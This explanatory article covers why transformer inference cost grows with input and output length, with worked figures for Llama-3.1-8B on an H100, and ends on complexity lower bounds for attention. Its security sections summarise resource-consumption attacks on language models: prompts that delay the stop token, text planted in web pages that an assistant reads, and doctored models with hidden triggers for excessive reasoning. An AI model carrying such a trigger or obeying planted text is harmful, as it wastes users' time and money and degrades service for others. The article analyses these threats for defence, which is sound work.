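# Why transformer inference cost grows with input length, and how inputs can force worst-case latency

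## How a transformer service answers a request

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of small units and relates each unit to the ones before it. Almost every large language model in wide use is a transformer. Most people use these models through a service. They send text over the internet, processors in a data centre run the model, and a reply comes back. Running a trained model is called inference, and it takes more processor time, memory and waiting when the model reads or writes more text. One user may ask for a synonym while another pastes in a whole contract and asks for a commentary on every clause, and the same machine may be serving both. The growth in work with length is a security problem as well as an engineering one, because anyone who chooses the input has some influence over how much work the machine does.

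### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a service receives the prompt "Name the largest planet." It first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, which are usually words or parts of words. Suppose this prompt gives five tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the five vectors through a stack of identical layers. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that each layer pairs an attention block with a feed-forward network. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that everything apart from attention treats each position independently. So attention is the only place where one token affects another and where the work for a token depends on how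 many tokens came before it.

Inside an attention block, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label to match it against, and the value like the content that a match delivers. For the token at position $i$, the block computes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t=1}^{i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

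where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The fraction on the left is the softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Consider the third token, "largest". Its query meets three keys, those of "Name", "the" and "largest" itself. If the scaled scores came out at 1, 0 and 2, their exponentials would be 2.72, 1 and 7.39, and dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The output $o_3$ is the average of the three value vectors under those weights. The fifth token needs five comparisons and the thousandth token needs a thousand, in every layer.

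All five prompt tokens are available at the start, so the processor can work on them in parallel. This phase, called prefill, ends with a probability for every possible next token, and the service uses these probabilities to pick one, such as "The". Prefill is typically compute-bound, meaning its speed is limited by how fast the processor can do arithmetic.

The rest of the reply is generated one token at a time, in the phase called decode. The model takes "The" as its new input and produces "largest", takes "largest" and produces "planet", and so on. Each step needs the token produced by the previous step, so the steps must run in sequence. Decode is usually memory-bound, meaning that its speed is limited by how fast the processor can read data from memory. At every step the processor must read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and for a single request it uses them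 to produce only one token. Kwon and colleagues attribute most of the latency of a single request to decode, though processing the prompt can take longer when a very long prompt gets a one-word answer.

After "The largest planet is Jupiter." the model produces a stop token, a special token that ends the output. The stop token is part of the vocabulary, so the model assigns it a probability at each step. Nobody knows in advance when the model will produce it, so services also set an output cap, a limit on output tokens at which they end the response.

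Caps on output length leave room for responses much longer than average. MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks for comparing AI hardware, set a cap of 10,240 output tokens for a medical summarization task whose average output is 1,250 tokens. It set a cap of 32,768 for hard problems in mathematics, science and coding. These problems need many reasoning tokens, the intermediate tokens that a model writes before its answer. Users often don't see reasoning tokens, but each one takes a decode step, like any other output token.

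### Why the service keeps keys and values

During decode, the model needs the keys and values of every earlier token in every layer to produce the token after "planet". It could get them by running the whole text through the model again at each step. In the example, the first output token would require processing five tokens, the second would require six, and the seventh and last (the stop token) would require eleven. The total is 56 token computations for a reply of six visible tokens.

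Most of that work repeats earlier work exactly. Each token attends only to itself and to tokens before it, so nothing the model writes later can change the key or value of "planet". The service can compute them once and store them in what is called the KV cache. With the cache, prefill processes five tokens and each of the six decode steps processes one, for a total of eleven. The service doesn't need to store older queries, because each is used only at its own position.

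The computation saved by caching grows quickly with length. Generating a 500-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,499 token computations with a cache and 624,750 without one, more than 400 times as many.

Even with the cache, longer texts take more computation and memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes how each new query still attends to all the cached keys and values, and each step then appends one more pair per layer. Every step therefore reads slightly more than the one before. The cache also takes up memory for as long as the request runs. Kwon and colleagues calculated that the cache for the 13-billion-parameter OPT model takes 800 KB per token, or up to 1.6 GB for one request at the model's limit of 2,048 tokens. GPUs, the processors that do most of this work, had tens of gigabytes of memory, so even a GPU storing nothing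 else could hold only a few tens of such requests.

### Several requests on one machine

Fetching all the weights to produce one token is wasteful, so services process several requests together in a batch. The processor then fetches the weights once per step and uses them to produce one token for each request. Batching is complicated because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Suppose a machine has room for two requests at once, and three are waiting: A will produce 3 tokens, B will produce 10 and C will produce 4. (These lengths aren't known in advance, and the example ignores prefill time.) With a static batch, A and B start together and C waits until both have finished, so A's place is empty for seven steps. Continuous batching lets requests join and leave the running batch at every decode step, so C takes A's place as soon as A is done.

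| Request | Output tokens | Steps occupied, static batch | Steps occupied, continuous batching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| B | 10 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| C | 4 | 11–14 | 4–7 |

C finishes at step 7 instead of step 14, and B is unaffected. A short request no longer has to wait for the longest request in an earlier batch to finish, which helps a good deal when one user's output is far longer than everyone else's.

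Requests can still affect one another. Li and colleagues point out that requests with different lengths and priorities now draw on the same pool of cache memory, and B keeps its share until the server has generated its last token. If memory runs short, the server may have to preempt a running request, which means removing it from the GPU and later reloading or recomputing its cache.

### Measuring the wait

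A user watching a reply appear on the screen experiences two delays, which a single average would not distinguish. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes definitions for both. It is a single-author draft that expired in July 2026, but MLCommons uses the same two measures.

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving its first output token. It includes network travel, authentication, any wait in the queue, and prefill. A slow first token can therefore result from a long prompt, or from a short prompt sent while the server was busy with other users' requests.

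Time per output token is the average delay between successive tokens after that:

$$\text{time per output token} = \frac{\text{total time} - \text{time to first token}}{\text{number of output tokens} - 1}$$

If the first token of a 101-token reply arrives after 0.5 seconds and the last after 5.5 seconds, the time per output token is 50 milliseconds, a rate of 20 tokens a second.

A request can stay within the limits on both measures and still run for a long time. MLCommons's stricter setting for the summarization task allows 2 seconds to the first token and 15 milliseconds for each one after it. At those limits, a reply of average length takes about 21 seconds, and a reply of the maximum length takes more than two and a half minutes. Studies of inputs that lengthen the output therefore also have to report total time or token counts.

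An average over many requests also hides how long individual requests take. If 985 of 1,000 requests take one second and 15 take a minute, the mean is just under two seconds, though no request took that time. Engineers therefore report percentiles. In this example, the 50th percentile, or median, is one second, and the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of requests do not exceed, is a minute. The high percentiles make up the tail of the distribution. MLCommons applies its limit on time to first token at the 99th percentile, so a machine fails if more than 1% of requests exceed the limit. The 99th percentile can still miss rarer slow requests. If only five of the 1,000 requests took a minute, it would be one second. Gaikwad puts the minimum sample at 1,000 requests for the 99th percentile and 10,000 for the 99.9th.

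### Average cases and chosen inputs

A latency percentile depends on the requests used to measure it. The MLPerf summarization task uses a fixed collection of medical articles, and a compliance test checks that the average output length stays within 10% of a reference value. This setup is sensible for comparing machines, but a good result describes performance on ordinary requests. The benchmark does not search for the request that would take longest.

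Computer scientists distinguish an algorithm's average case, the computation it needs on typical inputs, from its worst case, the most it needs on any input of a given size. Programmers often accept a very slow worst case if it almost never occurs by chance. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) showed that attackers can deny service by deliberately choosing inputs that trigger the worst case.

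Crosby and Wallach mainly targeted the hash table, a common structure for storing and finding items. A hash function uses each item's content to assign it to one of many buckets. Adding an item requires checking only a few others when the items are spread evenly, but if they all land in one bucket, each insertion may have to go through everything already there. The work for $n$ items then grows with $n^2$ instead of $n$. This practically never happens with random items. Crosby and Wallach computed sets of strings that all collide under the hash function of one version of the Perl programming language, and loaded about 90,000 of them. This took 6,506 seconds, nearly two hours. Another version of Perl, with a different hash function, loaded the same strings in under two seconds, so the volume of data was not the cause.

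They then attacked Bro, a program that monitors networks for intrusions. Its processing rate fell from about 1,200 packets a second to 24. An attack that needed less bandwidth than a dial-up modem made it drop as much as 71% of its traffic. The same kind of attack on Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, added only about 1.7 milliseconds of delay per request, so a bad worst case in one component does not necessarily make the whole service slow.

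Unlike a hash table, which can take two seconds or two hours to process the same number of items, a standard transformer does nearly the same arithmetic for any text with a given number of tokens. An attacker therefore adds work mainly by increasing the number of tokens, especially those the model writes. Crosby and Wallach favoured universal hashing, in which the program picks a secret random key at the start so that outsiders cannot work out which items will collide. This defence has no obvious counterpart in language models, because a long reply is often what an honest user asked for. Simple limits work for both. The Apache web server accepts 100 header fields per request by default, few enough that even quadratic work is small. An output cap similarly limits a model's work, provided the operator can set it low enough without cutting off replies to honest users.

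### Who can make a request costly

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers on generative AI by what they control, and those in three of its categories can exploit this.

A user with query access can send a computation-heavy request directly. Someone with control over resources can plant text in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. The planted text can be short, because a brief instruction can start a time-consuming task. A party with control over the model can change its weights. For example, a supplier could publish a doctored model for others to build on. NIST notes that hidden behaviour added this way can survive further training by the customer.

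Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected research examples of all three in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*: prompts that delay the stop token, slowdowns that reach a model through retrieved text, and models with a concealed trigger for excessive reasoning. They distinguish overthinking, where the output stays on task and ends normally, from unbounded drift, where the model repeats itself or no longer reaches a stop token in the normal way. During drift, the output cap may be the only thing that ends the response.

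Such attacks are usually measured by the amplification factor, which is the tokens or time a manipulated request uses divided by what the ordinary version uses. In the MLPerf summarization task, extending a reply of average length to the cap would multiply its output tokens by about eight. A large factor does not show that anyone else was harmed. NIST defines an attack on availability by its effect on the ability of other users or processes to get timely and consistent access. When a user sends the manipulated request, it can harm others only through a server they share. Text planted in a page directly affects the person whose assistant opens it, because that person has to wait and may also pay for the tokens.

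## What operation counts predict about cost and length

How far someone can amplify a request depends on how much processing each extra token needs, which anyone can calculate from the model's dimensions and the processor's specifications. The example throughout is Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights Meta released in 2024, running on a single NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. Llama-3.1-8B is a dense transformer, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token. Both the model and the GPU are old by the standards of late 2026, and the model is small, but its dimensions are public and the same formulas apply to larger dense transformers.

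| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters, or weights ($P$) | 8.03 billion |
| Layers ($L$) | 32 |
| Width, the length of each token's vector ($d$) | 4,096 |
| Query heads per layer | 32 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 8 |
| Head dimension | 128 |
| Bytes per stored number | 2 |
| Context limit | 131,072 tokens ("128K") |
| GPU memory | 80 GB |
| GPU memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB per second |
| GPU peak arithmetic speed | 989.5 trillion operations per second |

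*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) lists most of these constants and derives many of the formulas below. Its author is Tejinder Singh of Dell, not the Singh of Patel and Singh. NVIDIA's specifications give twice the arithmetic speed for this number format, but that figure assumes weights with a regular pattern of zeros, which an ordinary dense model lacks.

The attention block described earlier compared one query with each key. Real models make several such comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Each parallel copy is one of the heads listed in the table. Llama's 32 query heads work with vectors of 128 numbers each, and 32 times 128 gives the width of 4,096. The model has only eight sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set. In the earlier softmax formula, $d$ was the head dimension, 128, but from here on it is the full width.

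### Arithmetic in prefill

One multiplication or one addition counts as one operation. Each of the model's $P$ weights is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the weights require about $2P$ operations per token, or 16 billion for Llama, and about $2Pn$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens.

Attention comes on top. When a token attends to one earlier token, each head multiplies 128 pairs of numbers and adds them up to get the score, then multiplies 128 numbers of the value by the resulting weight and adds them to the output. That makes $4 \times 128$ operations per head, $4d$ per layer and $4Ld$ in the whole model, or 524,288 for Llama. The token at position $t$ does this $t$ times, once for each token up to and including itself. Adding up $1 + 2 + \dots + n$ gives $n(n+1)/2$, so for the whole prompt

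$$F_{\text{prefill}} \approx 2Pn + 2Ldn^2$$

The exponentials and divisions in the softmax add only about 0.6% to the attention term, by Singh's count.

The two terms are equal when $n = P/(Ld)$, which for Llama is about 61,000 tokens. The next table shows how slowly the quadratic term becomes the larger one. The last column is the total divided by the GPU's peak speed.

| Input tokens | Weight operations (trillions) | Attention operations (trillions) | Attention's share | Shortest possible time |
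|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.3 | 2% | 0.016 s |
| 10,000 | 161 | 26 | 14% | 0.19 s |
| 60,000 | 964 | 944 | 49% | 1.9 s |
| 131,072 | 2,105 | 4,504 | 68% | 6.7 s |

For most prompts, a transformer's arithmetic grows roughly in proportion to length, so the common description of it as quadratic is misleading. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the arithmetic by 11, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 multiplies it by 23.

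The crossover is approximate. About a billion of Llama's parameters are in two tables, one that turns tokens into vectors and one that turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Prefill only looks up rows in the first table and needs the second just at the last position. Excluding both tables from the count lowers the crossover to about 53,000 tokens. The crossover usually comes later in larger models, because parameters grow faster than layers times width. For Llama-3-70B, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, it is near 107,000 tokens.

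### Arithmetic and memory traffic in decode

A decode step processes a single token. If the context length at that step is $s$, the step takes $2P + 4Lds$ operations. It also has to read every weight from memory, 16.06 GB in Llama's case, and the whole KV cache. For each token the cache holds

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

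where the 2 stands for one key and one value. For Llama this is $2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072$ bytes, or exactly 128 KiB. A context of 1,000 tokens takes up 131 MB.

Prefill supplies the first output token, so a response of $m$ tokens takes $m-1$ decode steps. The first of these attends to $n+1$ tokens, the next to $n+2$, and so on. Over the whole response the number of cached tokens that the processor reads is therefore

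$$(m-1)n + \frac{m(m-1)}{2} \approx nm + \frac{m^2}{2}$$

The cache's size grows linearly with output length, while the total data read from it grows with the square of the output length. Li and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a 70-billion-parameter model writes 32K tokens after a 128K-token prompt. The cache for the prompt takes about 40 GiB, and rereading it at every step moves roughly 1.5 million GB in total.

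For short texts, Llama reads far more weight data than cache. With 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, it reads about 200 GB of cache and 16,000 GB of weights in total.

### The roofline model

Operations and bytes become comparable once both are expressed as time. The roofline model, which Patel and Singh use to compare accelerators, does this with two hardware limits. A processor can't finish sooner than its peak arithmetic speed allows, nor sooner than it can fetch the data:

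$$\text{time} \geq \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed}},\ \frac{\text{bytes}}{\text{bandwidth}}\right)$$

The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph, which plots achievable speed against arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read. The line slopes upward while memory is the limit, then runs flat at the processor's peak. For an H100, it flattens at $989.5/3.35 \approx 295$ operations per byte. Work below that intensity is memory-bound, and work above it is compute-bound.

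At a context length of 1,000, Llama's decode step performs 16.6 billion operations, which would take 17 microseconds at peak speed, but it also reads 16.2 GB, which takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the intensity is about 1 operation per byte. Prefill of a 1,000-token prompt reads the same weights once but uses each of them for 1,000 tokens, so its intensity is near 1,000. Above around 295 input tokens, arithmetic limits prefill speed rather than memory reads. Below that, prefill takes about as long as reading the weights once, whatever the prompt's length.

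Under this model, processing an input token in a 1,000-token prompt takes 16.5 microseconds and generating an output token takes 4,800 microseconds, about 290 times as long, although the two require almost the same amount of arithmetic.

These are the shortest times the hardware permits. Singh assumes that prefill reaches 70% of peak speed, which would raise the time for a full-length prompt from 6.7 seconds to 9.5. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online guide to running models on Google's TPU processors, warns that real systems rarely overlap reading and arithmetic perfectly. For decode, *VeriCache* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives about 5 ms per step at 5,000 tokens and 25 ms at 500,000 for a long-context version of the same model on an H100, compared with 5.0 and 24.4 ms from the formula.

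### FlashAttention cuts traffic, not arithmetic

The prefill figures assume that attention doesn't waste time moving data, but a straightforward implementation does. It computes the scores between all pairs of tokens, writes them to the GPU's main memory, reads them back to apply the softmax, writes out the resulting weights, and reads those back to combine the values. For a full-length Llama prompt, the scores for one head in one layer would take up 34 GB.

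*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to compute attention without storing the scores in the GPU's main memory. Each processing unit on a GPU has a small on-chip memory, 192 KB on the A100 (the H100's predecessor). Together, these memories transfer data about ten times faster than main memory. The algorithm loads a block of queries, keys and values into on-chip memory, computes that block's contribution to the output, then discards the scores and loads the next block.

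The softmax divides by a sum over all scores, which isn't known until the last block, so FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running sum, and rescales the sum whenever the maximum changes. For example, the token "largest" had scores of 1, 0 and 2. If the first block covers the scores 1 and 0, their exponentials relative to the maximum of 1 are 1 and 0.37, and the running sum is 1.37. The second block brings the score 2, which becomes the new maximum. Multiplying the old sum by $e^{-1}$ gives 0.50, and the new score adds 1, for a total of 1.50. Dividing the exponentials relative to 2 by this total gives weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, the same as before, because the method is exact apart from rounding.

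Dao and colleagues timed attention for the medium-sized GPT-2 at 1,024 tokens on an A100. FlashAttention cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 ms. The number of operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion because the test included the backward pass, a part of training in which FlashAttention recomputes scores instead of storing them. Inference needs only the forward pass, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives operation counts of the same order with or without FlashAttention.

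The $2Ldn^2$ term therefore remains with FlashAttention. Its memory traffic also grows with $n^2$, though with a much smaller constant, and Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can improve on that growth for every size of on-chip memory. FlashAttention also doesn't reduce the cache reads in decode. A decode step has one new query, so it never produces a large table of scores, and it has to read each cached key and value once in any case.

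### Making the cache smaller

Reducing cache traffic requires changing the model itself. In the original design, multi-head attention, every query head has its own keys and values. Multi-query attention gives all query heads a single shared set, which can hurt quality and make training unstable.

In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed grouped-query attention, a compromise in which each group of query heads shares one set of keys and values. They averaged the key and value matrices within each group of a trained T5 XXL, an older Google model, then trained the result for a further 5% of the original steps. With eight groups, the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, close to the 0.24 seconds of multi-query attention. The average score over seven tasks was 47.1, compared with 47.2 for the original model and 46.6 for multi-query attention. Their inputs were no longer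 than 2,048 tokens, and they cautioned that automatic scores for summaries measure quality imperfectly.

Llama-3.1-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which 32 query heads share eight sets of keys and values. The cache is therefore a quarter of the size it would be if each query head had its own set. Each query head still computes its own scores, so the number of attention operations stays the same.

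DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses keys and values instead of sharing them between heads. The model multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix to get a much shorter vector, the latent, and two further matrices can turn the latent back into keys and values for all heads. The service stores only the latent, which reduces the cache from $2 \times \text{heads} \times \text{head dimension}$ numbers per token and layer to the length of the latent, according to *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026). The design in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also stores one short key that carries the token's position. In DeepSeek-V2, the latent and this key total 576 numbers per token and layer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports a total cache of 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 516 KB for Llama-3.1-405B,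 which uses grouped-query attention.

The table below applies each design to the 8B model. Only the grouped-query row describes the actual model. The other rows keep the weights at 16.06 GB for simplicity, and the latent row uses DeepSeek-V2's 576 numbers.

| Attention design | Cache per token | Cache outweighs the weights beyond | Cache at 131,072 tokens | Full-length requests that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
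| Multi-head | 512 KiB | 31,000 tokens | 68.7 GB | 0 |
| Grouped-query, 8 sets | 128 KiB | 122,500 tokens | 17.2 GB | 3 |
| Latent | 36 KiB | 436,000 tokens | 4.8 GB | 13 |
| Multi-query | 16 KiB | 980,000 tokens | 2.1 GB | 29 |

The last column is the memory left beside the weights divided by the cache of one request, as in *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference with KV Offloading* (2026). For the real Llama that is $(80 - 16.06)/17.18 = 3.7$, so only three full-length requests fit. This counts a gigabyte as a billion bytes and ignores working memory, which would lower the result a little. Storing the cache with one byte per number instead of two would roughly double the result. These designs differ in how much memory a token takes, but in each one the cache still grows by a fixed amount with every token.

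The same figures give an estimate of how long it takes to restore a full-length request's cache after preemption. If the server copied the cache to main memory before removing the request, bringing 17.2 GB back over the standard PCIe link takes 0.27 seconds at the nominal 64 GB per second, or about 1.1 seconds at the 15 GB per second that *Understanding Bottlenecks* measured. If it didn't, recomputing the cache fully occupies the GPU for at least 6.7 seconds.

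### A long prompt or a long answer

Adding prefill and decode together gives a simple result for the arithmetic of a whole request:

$$F_{\text{total}} \approx 2P(n+m) + 2Ld(n+m)^2$$

The operation count depends only on the sum of input and output tokens. It is the same for 10,000 tokens in and 100 out as for 100 in and 10,000 out, although the two take very different amounts of time.

| | Long prompt, short answer | Short prompt, long answer |
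|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 10,000 | 100 |
| Output tokens | 100 | 10,000 |
| Operations | 189 trillion | 189 trillion |
| Cache at the end | 1.3 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Data read from memory | 1.7 TB | 167 TB |
| Prefill time | 0.19 s | 0.005 s |
| Decode time | 0.51 s | 49.9 s |
| Total time | 0.7 s | 50 s |

The request with the short prompt and 10,000-token answer takes about 70 times as long as the one with the 10,000-token prompt and 100-token answer, because the GPU reads the weights 10,000 times instead of 100. Even in the request with the long prompt, generating the 100 output tokens takes more time than processing the 10,000 input tokens. The two requests would look equal if server load were judged by arithmetic alone. An attacker with a fixed token budget can therefore cause much more delay with long outputs than with long prompts.

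### What batching changes

All of this assumed one request at a time. Batching spreads the weight reads, the largest cost of decode, over many users. It can't do the same for the cache reads, because each request normally has its own cache. How To Scale Your Model gives the resulting step time for a batch of $b$ requests:

$$\text{step time} = \frac{b \times \text{cache size}}{\text{bandwidth}} + \max\left(\frac{2bP}{\text{peak speed}},\ \frac{\text{weight bytes}}{\text{bandwidth}}\right)$$

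The next table applies it to Llama. The fourth column shows the GPU time per output token, which is the step time divided by the number of requests. The last column compares this with the time per input token for a prompt as long as the context.

| Context per request | Batch size | Step time | GPU time per output token | Ratio to an input token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms | 290 |
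| 1,000 | 32 | 6.0 ms | 0.19 ms | 11 |
| 1,000 | 256 | 14.8 ms | 0.06 ms | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 8.7 ms | 8.7 ms | 200 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 20.4 ms | 5.1 ms | 120 |

With short contexts, batching removes most of the difference in cost between output and input tokens. Some difference remains because reading 1,000 tokens of cache takes 39 microseconds for each request, however many requests are in the batch. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, only four requests fit in memory, and batching cuts the cost of each output token by less than half. Long requests are therefore expensive partly because they limit batching, the service's main way of saving money.

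Batching also lowers the context length above which each step reads more data from the cache than from the weights. For Llama, this length is 122,500 tokens with a single request, 3,800 with a batch of 32 and 479 with a batch of 256, according to Singh's table. In a busy service, cache reads can therefore exceed weight reads even in ordinary conversations. A smaller cache shortens each step and leaves room for more requests. How To Scale Your Model gives an example with Llama-2-13B on eight TPUs that have 128 GiB of memory in total. A batch of 64 requests with 8,192 tokens each would need 455 GiB, but with a cache one fifth the size it would need 112 GiB and fit.

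Each user waits for the full step, so going from a batch of 1 to a batch of 256 triples every user's time per output token, though it makes the service far more economical. The formula also predicts that one long request slows every request in its batch. If one of 32 requests has a context of 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, each step reads another 13 GB and takes 9.9 ms instead of 6.0 ms for all 32 users.

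### The slowest possible request

*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides a request's total time into waiting to be scheduled, processing the prompt and decoding. An operator can calculate a limit for the last two in advance, because input and output together can't exceed the context limit $C$, and the output can't exceed the cap $M$.

An output token takes at least 4.8 ms when a request runs alone, and replacing an input token with an output token always makes the request slower. The slowest request therefore uses the whole output cap and fills the rest of the context with input, so that $n = C - M$. For a request with the GPU to itself, the time is

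$$T_{\text{worst}} \approx \frac{2Pn + 2Ldn^2}{\text{peak speed}} + \frac{M \times \text{weight bytes} + (nM + M^2/2) \times \text{cache bytes per token}}{\text{bandwidth}}$$

Here are the results for Llama with several caps, including the two that MLCommons set for its summarization and reasoning tasks.

| Output cap | Input tokens | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 130,072 | 6.6 s | 9.9 s | 16 s |
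| 10,240 | 120,832 | 5.8 s | 99.5 s | 1.8 min |
| 32,768 | 98,304 | 4.2 s | 304 s | 5.1 min |
| None | 1 | under 0.01 s | 964 s | 16 min |

In the last row, only the context limit ends the response. Lowering the cap from 32,768 to 1,000 cuts the worst case by a factor of almost 19, even though the request can then contain more input.

In these cases, long prompts add time mostly during decode. With an output cap of 32,768 tokens, shortening the prompt to 100 tokens would cut the total to about three minutes. The other 98,000 input tokens take only four seconds to process, but they add about two minutes to decode because the GPU rereads their keys and values at every step.

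Real hardware falls short of its peak speeds, so these figures are lower bounds on worst-case time. Sharing the GPU with other requests adds more. If a batch has fewer than about 295 requests and they share no cache, a decode step reads at most the 80 GB that the GPU holds, which takes 24 ms. At that rate, 32,768 output tokens take 13 minutes. Preemption and other users' prefills can interrupt the steps and add to this time. The wait in the queue has no comparable limit, since it depends on how many other requests arrive and how long they run.

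### Why the content drops out

These formulas depend only on the number of input tokens, the number of output tokens, and constants of the model and the hardware, not on what the text says. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* likewise calculates the speed of a forward pass from the past context length and the batch size, once the model and how it is spread across GPUs are fixed.

In a dense model, the meaning of the text changes the numbers inside the vectors, but a matrix multiplication goes through the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever those numbers are. If the softmax gives an earlier token a weight of 0.0001, the processor still multiplies that token's value by 0.0001 and adds the result. A thousand tokens of random characters therefore take exactly as many operations as a thousand tokens of a difficult legal argument. Choosing different words doesn't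 increase the number of operations unless it also increases the number of tokens.

An attacker can fix the number of input tokens, but the output length depends on when the model generates a stop token, which depends on the prompt's content. With a 1,000-token prompt, Llama takes half a second if it stops after 100 tokens and 50 seconds if it stops after 10,000. Two prompts of the same length can therefore differ a hundredfold in running time, even though every step follows the same formula. Content also affects how many tokens a text becomes.

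Some services have other parts whose work depends on the data. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks. Prefix caches skip the prefill of openings that the server has already processed. Speculative decoding drafts several tokens with little compute and saves time only if the full model accepts them. Requests with identical token counts can therefore take different amounts of time in these systems.

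## Whether quadratic cost can be avoided in theory

The attention term in prefill grows with $n^2$ because the standard method computes a score for every pair of tokens. Nobody needs those scores for their own sake. For one head, the input consists of $n$ queries, $n$ keys and $n$ values, and the output is another $n$ vectors, so both grow only linearly with the text. FlashAttention avoids storing the table of scores but still computes every entry. A better algorithm might produce the same outputs, or nearly the same, without looking at most of the pairs. (From here on, $d$ is again the head dimension, 128 for Llama-3.1-8B.)

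Computer scientists call an algorithm truly subquadratic if its time grows no faster than $n^{2-c}$ for some fixed $c > 0$. An exponent of 1.9 would cut the work at 131,072 tokens by a factor of about three, and by more at longer lengths. Halving the work at every length wouldn't count. The definition usually allows a small error in the outputs, but the algorithm must stay within it for all possible queries, keys and values.

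### The orthogonal vectors problem

The evidence against such an algorithm comes from an older search problem. Take two lists of $n$ vectors made of 0s and 1s. Is there a pair, one vector from each list, that never has a 1 in the same position? The product of such a pair is zero, which makes the two vectors orthogonal. The vectors could be calendars in which a 1 marks a busy hour, and the task is then to find two people who are never busy at the same time. Here is an example with four hours and two people in each list:

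| | $b_1 = 1010$ | $b_2 = 1001$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1 = 1100$ | 1 clash | 1 clash |
| $a_2 = 0110$ | 1 clash | no clash |

Checking every pair takes time proportional to $n^2d$. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that for every $\delta > 0$ there is a constant $c$ such that no algorithm solves the problem in time $n^{2-\delta}$ for vectors of length $c \log n$. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), the best known algorithm takes time $n^{2-1/O(\log c)}$, which approaches $n^2$ as $c$ grows.

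A truly subquadratic attention algorithm would disprove the conjecture. The following sketch simplifies a construction from *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

1. Multiply each vector $a_i$ by $-C$ and use it as a query.
2. Use each $b_j$ as a key with the value 1.
3. Add one more key, made entirely of zeros, with the value 2.

The score of a pair is now $-C$ times its number of clashes, so an orthogonal pair scores 0 and any other pair scores $-C$ or less. The extra key always scores 0. If $C$ is $2\ln n$, the clashing keys together receive at most about $1/n$ of the weight. In the example with $C = 10$, the query for $a_1$ puts almost all its weight on the extra key and outputs 1.9999, while the query for $a_2$ splits its weight evenly between the extra key and $b_2$ and outputs 1.5. In general, an output near 2 means the vector has no orthogonal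 partner, and an output of 1.5 or less means it has at least one.

Preparing the inputs and scanning the outputs takes only about $nd$ steps, so attention in time $n^{1.9}$ would solve orthogonal vectors in about the same time. Accepting approximate outputs doesn't help, because the two cases stay distinguishable even if every output is off by 0.2. The argument also holds when tokens see only earlier ones, as in a language model, because the keys can come first in the sequence and the queries after them. The queries can also arrive one at a time, as in decode, so if the conjecture holds, a decode step averaged over a long output can't take much less than linear time in the context length.

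### Head dimension and the size of the scores

Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved the first quadratic lower bounds of this kind. Their bound for softmax attention requires $d$ to grow faster than $\log n$ and covers exact computation and approximation within a fixed relative error. They assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about logic problems that implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

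*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that, for $d$ of order $\log n$, whether attention can avoid quadratic cost depends on how large the entries of the queries and keys can be. The paper caps every entry at $B$ and divides each score by $d$, so no score exceeds $B^2$. If $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, the paper's algorithm approximates attention in almost linear time. Once $B$ is a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, SETH rules out any truly subquadratic algorithm.

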